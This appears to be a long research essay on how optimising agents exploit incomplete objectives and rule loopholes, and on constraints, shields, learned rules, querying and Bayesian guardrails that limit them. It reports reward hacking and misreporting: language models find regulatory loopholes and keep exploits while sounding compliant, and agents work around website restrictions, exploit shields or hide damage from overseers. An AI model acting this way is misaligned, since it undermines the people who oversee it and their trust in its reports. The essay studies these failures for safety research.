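When the agent has finished optimising, every ignored attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could increase its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts.

This may not do much harm if the minimum is tolerable, but a further theorem covers cases where it isn't. It applies if changing the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough. Optimising any incomplete objective then eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whatever optimisation algorithm is used.

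The damage may not be visible at first. In one example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. If the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, the true utility, the sum of all four, rises for a while, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two attributes they include.

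To see what constraints add, suppose an agent divides 12 units among a, b and c, none of which can be negative, and its objective counts only a. In one case, harms add up and the true value is √a + √b + √c, so each item has diminishing returns and the others can partly offset a shortage of one. In another, the true value is the smallest of the three, so having more of the others cannot make up for a shortage of any one item.

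| Constraints | Agent's choice (a, b, c) | True value if harms add up | True value if one shortage is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 0, 0 | 3.46 | 0 |
| b at least 4 | 8, 4, 0 | 4.83 | 0 |
| b and c at least 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 4 |

When harms add up, imposing half of the needed constraints gives more than half of the possible gain. Noise, litter and late parcels add up in this way, so a delivery company benefits from each one that it limits. If one omission is fatal, however, protecting one variable achieves nothing, because the agent still takes everything from another. For example, a life-support system that maintains pressure and temperature but not oxygen is no better than one that maintains nothing.

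The constraints also need the right limits. The next table puts the same minimum under b and c and varies it.

| Minimum for b and for c | Agent's choice (a, b, c) | True value if harms add up | True value if one shortage is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 1, 1 | 5.16 | 1 |
| 3 | 6, 3, 3 | 5.91 | 3 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 2, 5, 5 | 5.89 | 2 |
| 6 | 0, 6, 6 | 4.90 | 0 |

In every row the agent gives b and c exactly the minimum. If someone writes "at least 1" as an emergency floor and expects the agent to stay near 4, the agent will still give only 1. An optimiser goes all the way to the limit, so a limit that is too low determines the actual outcome as well as the worst case. When harms add up, though, even a minimum of 1 provides two thirds of the possible improvement. Setting a higher minimum to be safe works only up to a point, since a minimum of 6 leaves nothing for a.

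### Objectives that mention everything

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that including every attribute in the objective isn't always a sufficient remedy, because the objective can still weigh the attributes wrongly. The paper builds on a criticism by Neth (2026), who noted that the earlier theorem covers only objectives that omit something.

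In the budget example, let the objective be 2a + b + c. It includes all three items, but each unit spent on a adds twice as much to the objective, so the agent again chooses (12, 0, 0). Cross and colleagues prove that an objective of this kind can drive the true value to some level η or below exactly when at least one efficient outcome is worth η or less to people. An outcome is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Their example is a restaurant's AI whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It might buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction entirely to serve as many meals as possible.

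The theorem shows that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. One of their constructions agrees with human values except around a thin spike at the worst possible state, and they describe it as not particularly natural.

Their work also contains a good argument for constraints, although they don't use it that way. If b and c must each get at least 4 of the 12 units in the budget, the agent chooses (4, 4, 4) whether its objective is a or 2a + b + c. If a must also get at least 4, (4, 4, 4) is the only possible division, so the weights don't matter.

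Another of their examples is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one of them, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, which makes them crash. An agent that agreed with people about the first three outcomes but gave the crash a value of 1 would choose the crash. A rule forbidding the crash would leave the agent's objective just as wrong, but the agent would then let both trains go straight, which is the best outcome.

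Each added switch doubles the number of outcomes. Cross and colleagues note that checking the agent's values for every outcome soon becomes impractical. The rule "no two trains on the same stretch of track" stays the same length however many switches there are.

A constraint corrects only the errors it covers. Singha (2026) observes in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints, including those a shield enforces, and still exploit a flawed reward. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for visible cleanliness might hide the rubbish in a cupboard. A shield against collisions would not prevent this, because the robot can reach the cupboard without bumping into anything.

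### A program that exploited the amendments too

EURISKO is an early example of an explicit program exploiting exact rules. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built it around written heuristics, or rules of thumb, and used it to design fleets for a naval war game tournament. The rules required each fleet to keep a certain share of its tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders.

One heuristic led Lenat to consider using warships as the tenders. Whenever a ship in the front line suffered moderate damage, it traded places with an undamaged warship from the rear. The rules explicitly permitted this exchange, but players had only used it in desperation, near the end of battles that were almost stalemates. The tournament's directors thought the tactic too powerful, and from 1982 they made the exchange slower.

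Lenat reported that the rule changes introduced more loopholes than they removed. One loophole arose because damaged ships reduced the agility of the whole fleet. The new design included a ship that fired on itself and sank when damaged, so that the rest of the fleet stayed agile.

Better enforcement wouldn't have prevented any of this, because every move was legal. The rules of a war game are far more precise than most laws, which suggests that precision alone doesn't close loopholes. The program's explicitness let Lenat name the heuristic behind the fuel tenders afterwards, but it didn't help the directors foresee the self-sinking ship.

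EURISKO is only one case, and Lenat, who reported it, worked closely with the program and shared in its discoveries. The game was also a contest, and looking for unexpected advantages is part of competing.

### Training language models on rules with known gaps

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, to test whether language models would discover loopholes when rewarded only for good results. Thirty-two of the systems are real regulations, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, with the amendments that closed their loopholes removed. Another 20 are invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes into fictional worlds.

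The model read the regulation and the scoring rules and wrote a plan in ordinary language. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second language model translated the plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out the consequences from a fixed description of the environment, and calculated a score. The first model never saw the list or the description. After each round, the system turned every successful exploit into a written patch, which the first model had to obey from then on. Plans that violated a patch scored zero.

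On the real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that authorities had closed, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched one of them. An automated judge identified the matches and agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

In the airline example, the model earned points for reaching a destination cheaply. Its plan was "hidden city" ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to somewhere further on and gets off at the stopover. The plan allowed only carry-on luggage, because airlines send checked bags to the final destination. It also avoided linking a frequent flyer account to these bookings, because airlines can confiscate miles from customers who skip flights. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments that the researchers had removed.

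For drug patents, the discoveries came in roughly their historical order. The first patch closed a loophole that Congress had also closed in 2003, which let manufacturers delay generic competitors with repeated 30-month stays. Later patches restricted payments to competitors for delaying their products, which the Supreme Court made subject to antitrust scrutiny in 2013. The last patches resembled bills that Congress has not passed.

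These results are striking, but they don't show that training was the main cause. Liu and colleagues compared training with three methods that left the model's weights unchanged. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |
| Many attempts without feedback | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
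| Repeated prompting with the patches | 42.81 | 46.46 | 50.92 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |

Training found the most loopholes in the real regulations, but asking the untrained model for many high-scoring plans found most of that number, and did better than training in the fictional worlds. The model may have read about the real loopholes, which were public knowledge, but that doesn't explain why every method also found about half of the loopholes planted in the fictional worlds.

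Larger penalties had little effect. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the points deducted for bad outcomes by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones. We would expect this if a good loophole avoids the penalised outcome, because the size of a penalty makes no difference when it never applies.

### What happened as the patches accumulated

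Liu and colleagues extended five of the runs from 10 rounds to 100. In the airline run, the model found 65 distinct loopholes and the system accumulated 54 patches. The drug patent run produced 64 loopholes and 58 patches. The run on American basketball's salary cap produced only 12 of each, so some rule systems seem to have far fewer gaps than others.

The patches had some effect. Most of the runs reached their highest scores early. By the last round, none of the model's plans passed in four of the five runs, and 17% passed in the fifth. This could mean that the patches had closed the profitable gaps, or that there were so many patches that the model could hardly write an acceptable plan.

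Liu and colleagues also found that later plans often kept the same exploit while sounding more compliant. Many patches restricted the visible way of earning points but left the underlying mechanism unchanged. When they asked the model to check its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

They suggest using the same process to test a regulation before it takes effect, with human experts checking the results. Shield designers could do this too. If an optimiser finds a gap in the shield during simulation, they can close it, but only if they recognise that the behaviour is a loophole and not just an ingenious solution.

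Some evidence comes from outside simulations. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions on real websites, they usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Learners that depend on their shield

An optimiser can also come to rely on its constraints. When the shield was removed, the Snake agents that had trained with it were usually less safe than agents trained without one. In the grid tasks of Carr and colleagues, switching a shield off abruptly led to far more violations than phasing it out. The direct evidence comes from small simulated tasks like these, but the mechanism is simple enough to expect elsewhere.

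Suppose the cart earns reward for speed, and a post-shield replaces any unsafe choice with braking. If the cart receives the reward for whatever the shield makes it do, it can learn to choose "speed up" on every turn. It then does as well as a cart that has learned when to brake, so nothing in its training favours braking. When it is six cells from the wall at top speed, only the shield keeps it from crashing.

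This matters even if nobody switches the shield off. When the cart's sensor reported seven cells instead of six, the shield permitted a move after which the cart could no longer stop. A controller that had learned to start braking at eight cells would have stopped in time despite the error. When a learner leaves all the braking to the shield, the shield is the only layer of protection, though engineers may be counting on the agent's own caution as a second.

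An agent can even use its shield to earn more reward. For example, a shuttle bus's controller might be allowed to brake only gently, for the comfort of its passengers, while its shield brakes hard to prevent a collision. If the controller is rewarded for arriving early, its best plan is to approach each stop at full speed and let the shield do the braking. The bus never crashes, but the hard braking makes the ride uncomfortable. To prevent this, someone has to notice it and penalise the controller whenever the shield intervenes, which brings back the problem of choosing the right size for a penalty.

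### From written rules to enforced ones

SocioHack used rules in ordinary language, which language models interpreted. Liu and colleagues say that they didn't test formal rule verification and that readers should interpret the failure of their defences narrowly. Some of their results probably wouldn't carry over to a shield, because a shield's automaton tracks events rather than descriptions of them. A plan can sound compliant to a language model, but if the tank overflows, the automaton enters its error state whatever the agent wrote about its intentions.

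*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) argues that any rule given to a machine is open to several interpretations, and that this affects every machine that can act on the world and innovate, not just superintelligent ones. Formal rules partly answer this objection, because a formula such as G(level < 100) has only one interpretation within its logic. The ambiguity returns when someone has to decide which states of the world satisfy a predicate such as "harm".

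Other loopholes would remain even if the rules were perfectly enforced. Even if an airline automatically verified that every checked bag travels to the final destination, a passenger with only carry-on luggage could still get off at the stopover. EURISKO's fleets are better evidence of such loopholes, because the rules of the war game were precise and the fleets obeyed them.

What a rule forbids probably matters more than the language it is written in. Yudkowsky's programmers forbade means, such as administering heroin, and the AI found other means to the same end. A computed shield can forbid an outcome, and it then blocks every route to that outcome in the environment model, including routes its designers never thought of. The cart therefore has no unblocked strategy that ends at the wall.

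The programmers could likewise forbid the outcome "a person is under the influence of a drug they didn't freely choose", instead of listing drugs and delivery methods. But they would have to define "freely choose" precisely enough for a program to evaluate it. The cart's model needs only a distance and a speed, while this model would have to predict how people respond to payments, advertisements and persuasion, because a shield can't block a route that its model leaves out.

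## Constraints that are learned, asked about or held with uncertainty

Few people could write a formula for "freely choose", but most can recognise a clear case of pressure. Several methods build constraints from people's judgments and behaviour, so that nobody has to write the whole rule in advance.

| Method | What people supply | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Recordings of people who obey the unwritten rule, the reward they were pursuing and a model of the world | A list of forbidden states and actions |
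| Preferences | Comparisons between runs, with a label of safe or unsafe for each run | A numerical cost for each step |
| Warnings | An alarm whenever the agent does something dangerous | Rules in ordinary language |
| Questions | A list of named features and a few answers | A list of the features the agent may change |
| Bayesian guardrail | A set of theories about the world and evidence about harm | A cautious estimate of each action's risk |

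### Inferring a rule from people who obey it

Inverse constraint learning algorithms infer constraints from the routes that skilled demonstrators avoid. For example, if skilled pilots are trying to save time but always fly a delivery drone along a five-cell route when a four-cell route exists, something must be keeping them off the shorter one.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a program a model of the world without the constraint, the reward that the demonstrators are pursuing and a set of candidate constraints. The program assumes that people usually choose well but sometimes don't, so the probability of a path ξ grows exponentially with its reward R(ξ):

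$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

Z is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over all permitted paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Forbidding a path takes it out of the sum, so every remaining path becomes more likely. The program searches for the constraint that removes the most probability without ruling out any path that a demonstrator took.

Say the reward is minus the number of cells flown, and the drone has three possible routes, of four, five and eight cells.

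| Forbidden routes | Probability of the five-cell route |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Four cells | 95% |
| Eight cells | 27% |
| Four and eight cells | 100% |

A ban on the four-cell route would explain the recordings well, but a ban on the eight-cell route would explain almost nothing, because pilots in a hurry would hardly ever have flown it anyway. That route might cross a hospital's helipad, where the hospital bans drones, or it might just be long. The recordings would look the same either way, so we can't use them to tell a forbidden action from one that was never useful.

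The last row of the table shows the opposite danger. The recordings are most probable when everything that nobody demonstrated is forbidden, so an unrestricted search always ends up forbidding all of it. Scobee and Sastry therefore add constraints one at a time and stop when the next one improves the fit by less than a threshold. With their threshold, the program would forbid the four-cell route and leave the eight-cell route open. If a crane later blocked the five-cell route, the drone would fly over the helipad.

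The same thing happened in their simulated 9-by-9 grid. From 100 demonstrations the program recovered most of the constraints, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left because the goal lay to the right and nobody had a reason to make that move. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The program detected the obstacle but marked only some of its cells, and it also forbade three free cells.

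The designers still have to specify what the demonstrators wanted. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so researchers generally assume they know the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints. If the pilots avoided the short route because it was bumpy, and the assumed reward ignores comfort, the program will report a prohibition that doesn't exist. The demonstrators must also obey the rule every time, because if one pilot took the short route even once, the program would not learn that it is forbidden.

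*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods learn the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, which is larger than the set of failures their users might expect. Skilled drivers of the cart never reach (3, 3), where it is three cells from the wall at speed 3, so the learned constraint excludes that state as well as the wall. A shield can use this set directly, because it is everything outside the safe region. But the set is correct only for the brakes and track used in the demonstrations. A constraint learned on the dry track permits (4, 3), from which a cart on the slippery track can't be sure of stopping. Engineers who had written "never hit the wall" instead could recompute the safe region for the new track.

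A shield can enforce learned constraints as strictly as handwritten ones. The difficulty is getting the constraints right, and some ways of improving them are risky. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) notes that current methods often assume continued exploration of the environment, which can be costly or unsafe.

### Comparing runs

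Expert demonstrations are expensive, and some tasks have no experts. In the method of Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, people only have to compare. They look at two runs of the agent, pick the one they prefer and label each as safe or unsafe. A neural network then learns a cost for every step, and Ĉ(τ) is the total for a run τ. The standard way to fit such a network is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring run 1 to run 2 is

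$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat{C}(\tau_1) - \hat{C}(\tau_2)}}$$

The training also pushes the totals of safe runs below 0 and the totals of unsafe runs above 0. The agent must then keep its average total at or below 0.

A network can rank runs correctly and still misjudge their average cost. Suppose nine runs have a true cost of 10 each and one has a cost of 150. The average is 24, which exceeds the true limit of 20. The network might give each of the nine safe runs a total of −1 and the bad run 8.5. It has ranked and labelled every run correctly, but its average is −0.05, so the agent appears to comply. Li and colleagues expect such errors because accidents tend to come in series. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to have another accident soon, so a few runs have far higher costs than the rest, and the standard model underestimates the difference.

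The remedy is a "dead zone", which pushes the totals of unsafe runs above a positive number δ instead of just above 0. If a dead zone of 1 raised the bad run's total from 8.5 to 9.5, the average would become 0.05 and the agent would have to change its behaviour. The table gives the true costs of trained agents on three simulated navigation tasks.

| Task | Cost limit | Agent given the true cost | Standard preference model | With dead zone |
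|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push a box | 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Press a button | 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

With the dead zone, agents earned about as much reward as those given the true cost on two of the tasks, but earned a third less on the box-pushing task. Another earlier method was so cautious that its agent earned a quarter of the available reward on the goal task. On the button task, the standard model was slightly more accurate than the model with the dead zone (82% against 80%), but its agent exceeded the limit by more than a quarter. Testing a learned constraint on labelled examples can therefore miss the errors that matter once an agent optimises against it.

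A program, rather than people, labelled all of these runs from the true cost, without mistakes, within a budget of 20,000 queries per task. Most of the runs came from an agent that had trained with the true cost, which designers who need this method wouldn't have. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume feedback without noise or inconsistencies. When the size of the dead zone, δ, was set to 2, agents became too cautious, so the method adjusts δ during training until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the labelled share.

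The result limits an average, so it isn't a hard constraint. A shield could block every step with a high learned cost, but the network was trained on labels for whole runs, which don't show which step made a run unsafe. The designers have replaced the written rule with a formula for how people judge risk, and errors in the standard formula made agents more dangerous.

### One bit of warning

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested a much cruder kind of feedback. A language model with fixed weights plans a route through a small grid. After each attempt it learns which steps were dangerous, but not why. It then writes rules for itself in plain English, and can carry only those rules into the next round. The main experiments ran for three rounds of three attempts each.

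In one grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing it down into a corner, where the agent can't retrieve it, gives a visible score of 45. A longer route that pushes the box sideways gives 43. A score hidden from the agent deducts 10 points for trapping the box. Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with a median hidden score of 35 when it received no warnings and 43 when it did. It wrote that entering the box's cell was dangerous from the north and safe from the west.

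Across five such grids, the model's median number of warnings in the last round was zero. In the grids where Gallego tried giving a single warning per attempt, without indicating the step, the model reached the same final behaviour, sometimes a round later. Without warnings, reviewing past attempts could make the model's plan worse. In a grid called Boat Race, the model's first plan was already safe and had a hidden score of 20, but after the model reflected on the visible reward alone, the median hidden score fell to −10. Gallego describes this as reward hacking, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so reflection seems to have led the model to a plan that was worse on both measures.

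The warnings came from the hidden score, so somebody had already defined the harm. Gallego answers this objection by arguing that recognising a dangerous action is easier than writing a rule about it. A reviewer may see that a push was a mistake without working out that its direction mattered. This answer is good for harms that are visible immediately but weaker for harms that take months to appear, and Gallego's warnings always came promptly.

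False alarms did limited damage. When half of all harmless steps also triggered a warning, hidden scores fell by 15% on average, though by 59% in the worst grid. Gallego didn't test missed alarms but expects them to do more damage. The agent also has to do something dangerous before it receives a warning. This is acceptable in a simulation, but an agent that learned in real use would have to cause each kind of harm at least once.

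The rules aren't hard constraints while a language model decides how to follow them, but people can read them and translate the good ones into formulas for a shield. Before translating a rule, they should check whether it describes the danger or only the place where it occurred. In another grid, with a corner to the east, entering the box's cell from the west would push the box into the corner and trap it, yet that move counts as safe under the learned rule.

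### Finding the purpose behind a list of patches

Programmers who patch an agent's rules after each failure also give it examples of what they don't want. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that the agent should learn from the whole list of patches. His example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, which is the nearest unblocked strategy. When they forbid that too, it breaks a red one. A robot that looked for what the patches had in common might conclude that it shouldn't break any vases. It already has to generalise a little, because even the rule about white vases must apply in every room and in any light.

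How far it should generalise depends on where the patches came from. Suppose it considers two rules, one protecting 10 kinds of vase and the other protecting those vases and 90 other fragile things. If the programmers had drawn three examples at random from everything they wanted to protect, getting three vases would be 1,000 times more likely under the narrow rule. But they only wrote patches for what the robot had broken. If the robot had worked only in rooms full of vases, both rules would predict the same patches, so the list would give no reason to prefer either. As with the eight-cell route, examples may be missing only because the situation never arose.

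Armstrong hoped that patches on many subjects would let an AI infer quite different restrictions, such as not imprisoning small children. He also asked whether it might learn to manipulate people instead. Any list of patches fits the hypothesis that programmers object to whatever they notice, and a robot that adopted this hypothesis could hide the pieces of anything it broke. Armstrong's proposal leaves the designers to decide which generalisations the robot considers and how plausible each one is at the start. They could reduce the danger by having the robot state its general rule, then approving or correcting that rule before giving it to a shield.

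### Asking which features may change

An agent that can state its guesses can also ask the user about them. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), a planner has a complete model of the world, described by features such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. Some features are free, meaning the user doesn't mind if they change, and others are locked. The rest are unknown because the user hasn't mentioned them, and the planner treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

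Suppose a robot has to turn off a switch and can reach it in four ways. It doesn't know how the user feels about the carpet, the box or the door.

| Route | Steps | Features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | 8 | Carpet |
| Past the box, after moving it, and through the door | 10 | Box and door |
| Around the box and through the door | 14 | Door |
| The long way round | 20 | None |

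Without asking, the robot must go the long way round. If it may interrupt the user once to ask about two features, Zhang and colleagues use minimax regret to choose which two. For each pair, the planner finds the answers under which asking about some other pair would have been most useful, and counts the steps lost by not asking about that pair instead. It then picks the pair with the smallest loss.

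| Question | Worst case | Steps lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | The carpet is locked, and the box and door are free | 4 |
| Carpet and box | The carpet is locked, and the box and door are free | 10 |
| Box and door | Only the carpet is free | 12 |

In the worst case for the first question, the robot learns that it may open the door and needs 14 steps, 4 more than if it had asked about the box and the door. With the second question, in the same case, it would learn that the box may move but not that the door may open, so it would still need 20 steps instead of 10. The robot therefore asks about the carpet and the door.

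The planner also ignores any feature that no best route would change, whatever the user answered, so it never asks about a box in a far corner. In tests on random grids with ten carpets, the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search and took much less time.

If the robot knows no acceptable route at all, it needs a different strategy. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, try to minimise the expected number of questions until the robot either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. In a version of their example, two routes share a door, which is free with probability 0.5. One route then crosses a carpet and the other moves a box, each free with probability 0.6. Asking about the door first settles the matter at once half the time, because a locked door rules out both routes. The expected number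 of questions is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3) = 1.7$$

A robot that started with the carpet, because the user is more likely to approve it, would need 2.24 questions on average.

Explicit specification has an advantage here. This planner can ask "May I open the door?" only because its model has a feature for the door that the user also understands. Zhang and colleagues take such features as given. A shield can enforce a safety property around any agent, including a network that maps camera images straight to motor commands, but such a network has no comparable list of features to ask about.

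The answers also become hard constraints, because the planner excludes any plan that changes a locked or unknown feature. A poorly chosen question wastes time but does not make the agent less safe. Asking is therefore the easiest of these methods to combine with a shield.

But the planner can only ask about the features on its list. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that pushes a box over a rug without knowing that this dirties the rug. If the rug's cleanliness isn't a listed feature, the planner predicts no change and doesn't ask. The user can also give permission without considering every consequence. For example, Zhang and colleagues mention that an open door may let the cat out, which may not occur to a user who approves opening it. Misspecification can now occur in the feature list and the model of what each action changes, though a reviewer may spot a missing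 feature more easily than a flaw in a reward formula.

### Trusting the most worried plausible theory

A planner with one model of the world cannot represent the possibility that the model is wrong. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use many models, which they call theories, and compare them to a committee. Each member has a theory that fits the data, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the only member who correctly expects harm. If the agent acts only when the most worried member accepts the risk, it is safe whichever member is right.

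A member whose theory has predicted badly shouldn't have a veto, however. Bayesian statistics gives each theory a prior probability, which is its plausibility before any data, and a posterior probability, which also reflects how well it predicted the data. Rank the theories by posterior probability. Keep a theory if its own probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories above it, and call the kept set $I^\alpha$. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α < δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action,

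$$P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(H = 1 \mid x, \tau_i)$$

H = 1 means that harm occurs, x is the situation together with the proposed action, τ* is the true theory and P(τ*) is its prior probability. The probabilities of harm are also conditioned on the data so far. The guardrail blocks the action if the right side is above a chosen threshold, just as a probabilistic shield blocks an action if its own estimate of the risk is too high.

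Suppose a drone has three theories about a gusty street, all equally plausible at first, and one of them is true.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| The gusts are weak | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| The gusts are strong | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| The street is a wind tunnel | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Weighting each prediction by its probability gives a risk of about 0.05. With α = 0.05, the drone keeps the first two theories and uses a risk of 0.30. By the theorem, this kind of bound is reliable with probability at least 0.85. With α = 0.01, the drone keeps all three theories and uses a risk of 0.90, and the probability rises to at least 0.97. Making the bound more reliable therefore makes the drone more cautious. This effect grows with the number of theories, because each one's prior probability is then smaller. With 1,000 theories that start out equally plausible and a reliability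 of 0.95, α must be below 0.00005, so a theory with one chance in 10,000 of being true could ground the drone.

The most important condition is that the set contains the true theory, with a prior probability above zero. The theorem also assumes exact posterior probabilities, which usually take too much computation to obtain. A second bound in the paper applies once the agent has enough data from independent observations, but it doesn't specify how much. An agent that adapts its behaviour to what it observes also doesn't produce independent observations.

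To test the idea, Bengio and colleagues simulated a slot machine with ten levers that explodes when a payout is too high, so profit and safety conflict. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every pull, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few pulls and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging the theories. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory allowed many deaths when its threshold was 0.1, because the risks add up over 25 pulls.

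The method also offers some protection against an agent that tampers with the records. The theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well as long as the records are accurate, so both are likely to stay in the set if α is small enough. If tampering counts as a harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

Developers don't have to write a safety constraint, but they need a process that generates evidence about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. They suggest that the theories could also cover different readings of a rule in ordinary language, so that the most cautious plausible reading applies. A program can enforce the threshold strictly, whatever the reward, but the threshold applies to an estimate, and the paper lists as an open problem how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the estimator.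 In their later paper on superintelligent agents, Bengio and colleagues propose using a "Scientist AI" as the estimator, a system trained to explain the world without pursuing goals in it. They expect its estimates to improve with more computing power, but the plan doesn't help if every theory leaves out the same danger.

### Being uncertain about the objective itself

A constrained agent still optimizes its reward and may gain from finding a gap in the guardrail. Russell's preferred remedy is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer the payoff from what the person says and does, instead of being given a complete objective or list of constraints.

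Suppose a robot could clear a desk. It estimates an 80% chance that this would be worth 10 points to the owner and a 20% chance that it would ruin a careful arrangement of papers, a loss of 20 points.

| Choice | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Leave the desk alone | 0 |
| Clear it | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Ask first, and clear it only if the owner agrees | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |

The robot asks because it expects to serve the owner better by asking, and it would let the owner switch it off for the same reason. This addresses Russell's loophole principle more directly than any of the learned constraints do, because the robot has no goal of its own that a prohibition could block.

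How readily the robot defers depends on how uncertain it is. If it were 99% sure that the owner wanted a clear desk, asking would gain only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 points, so it wouldn't ask if interrupting the owner lost 1 point. If the owner is away, the robot in the table clears the desk, because the expected value is 4 points for clearing it and 0 for leaving it alone. It does this even though it estimates a one-in-five chance of doing damage. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would block that action. An assistance game has no hard constraint, so a large enough expected benefit can justify any risk.

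The designers still have to specify which objectives the person might have and how the person's behaviour reflects them. If none of the possible objectives includes quiet, no number of complaints will teach the robot that the owner dislikes noise, because it will attribute them to something else. The robot may also misread ordinary behaviour. For example, a program that assumes pilots are in a hurry will misread a detour around turbulence. A robot that becomes confident in the wrong objective has little reason to ask, and only a constraint added from outside can block its actions.
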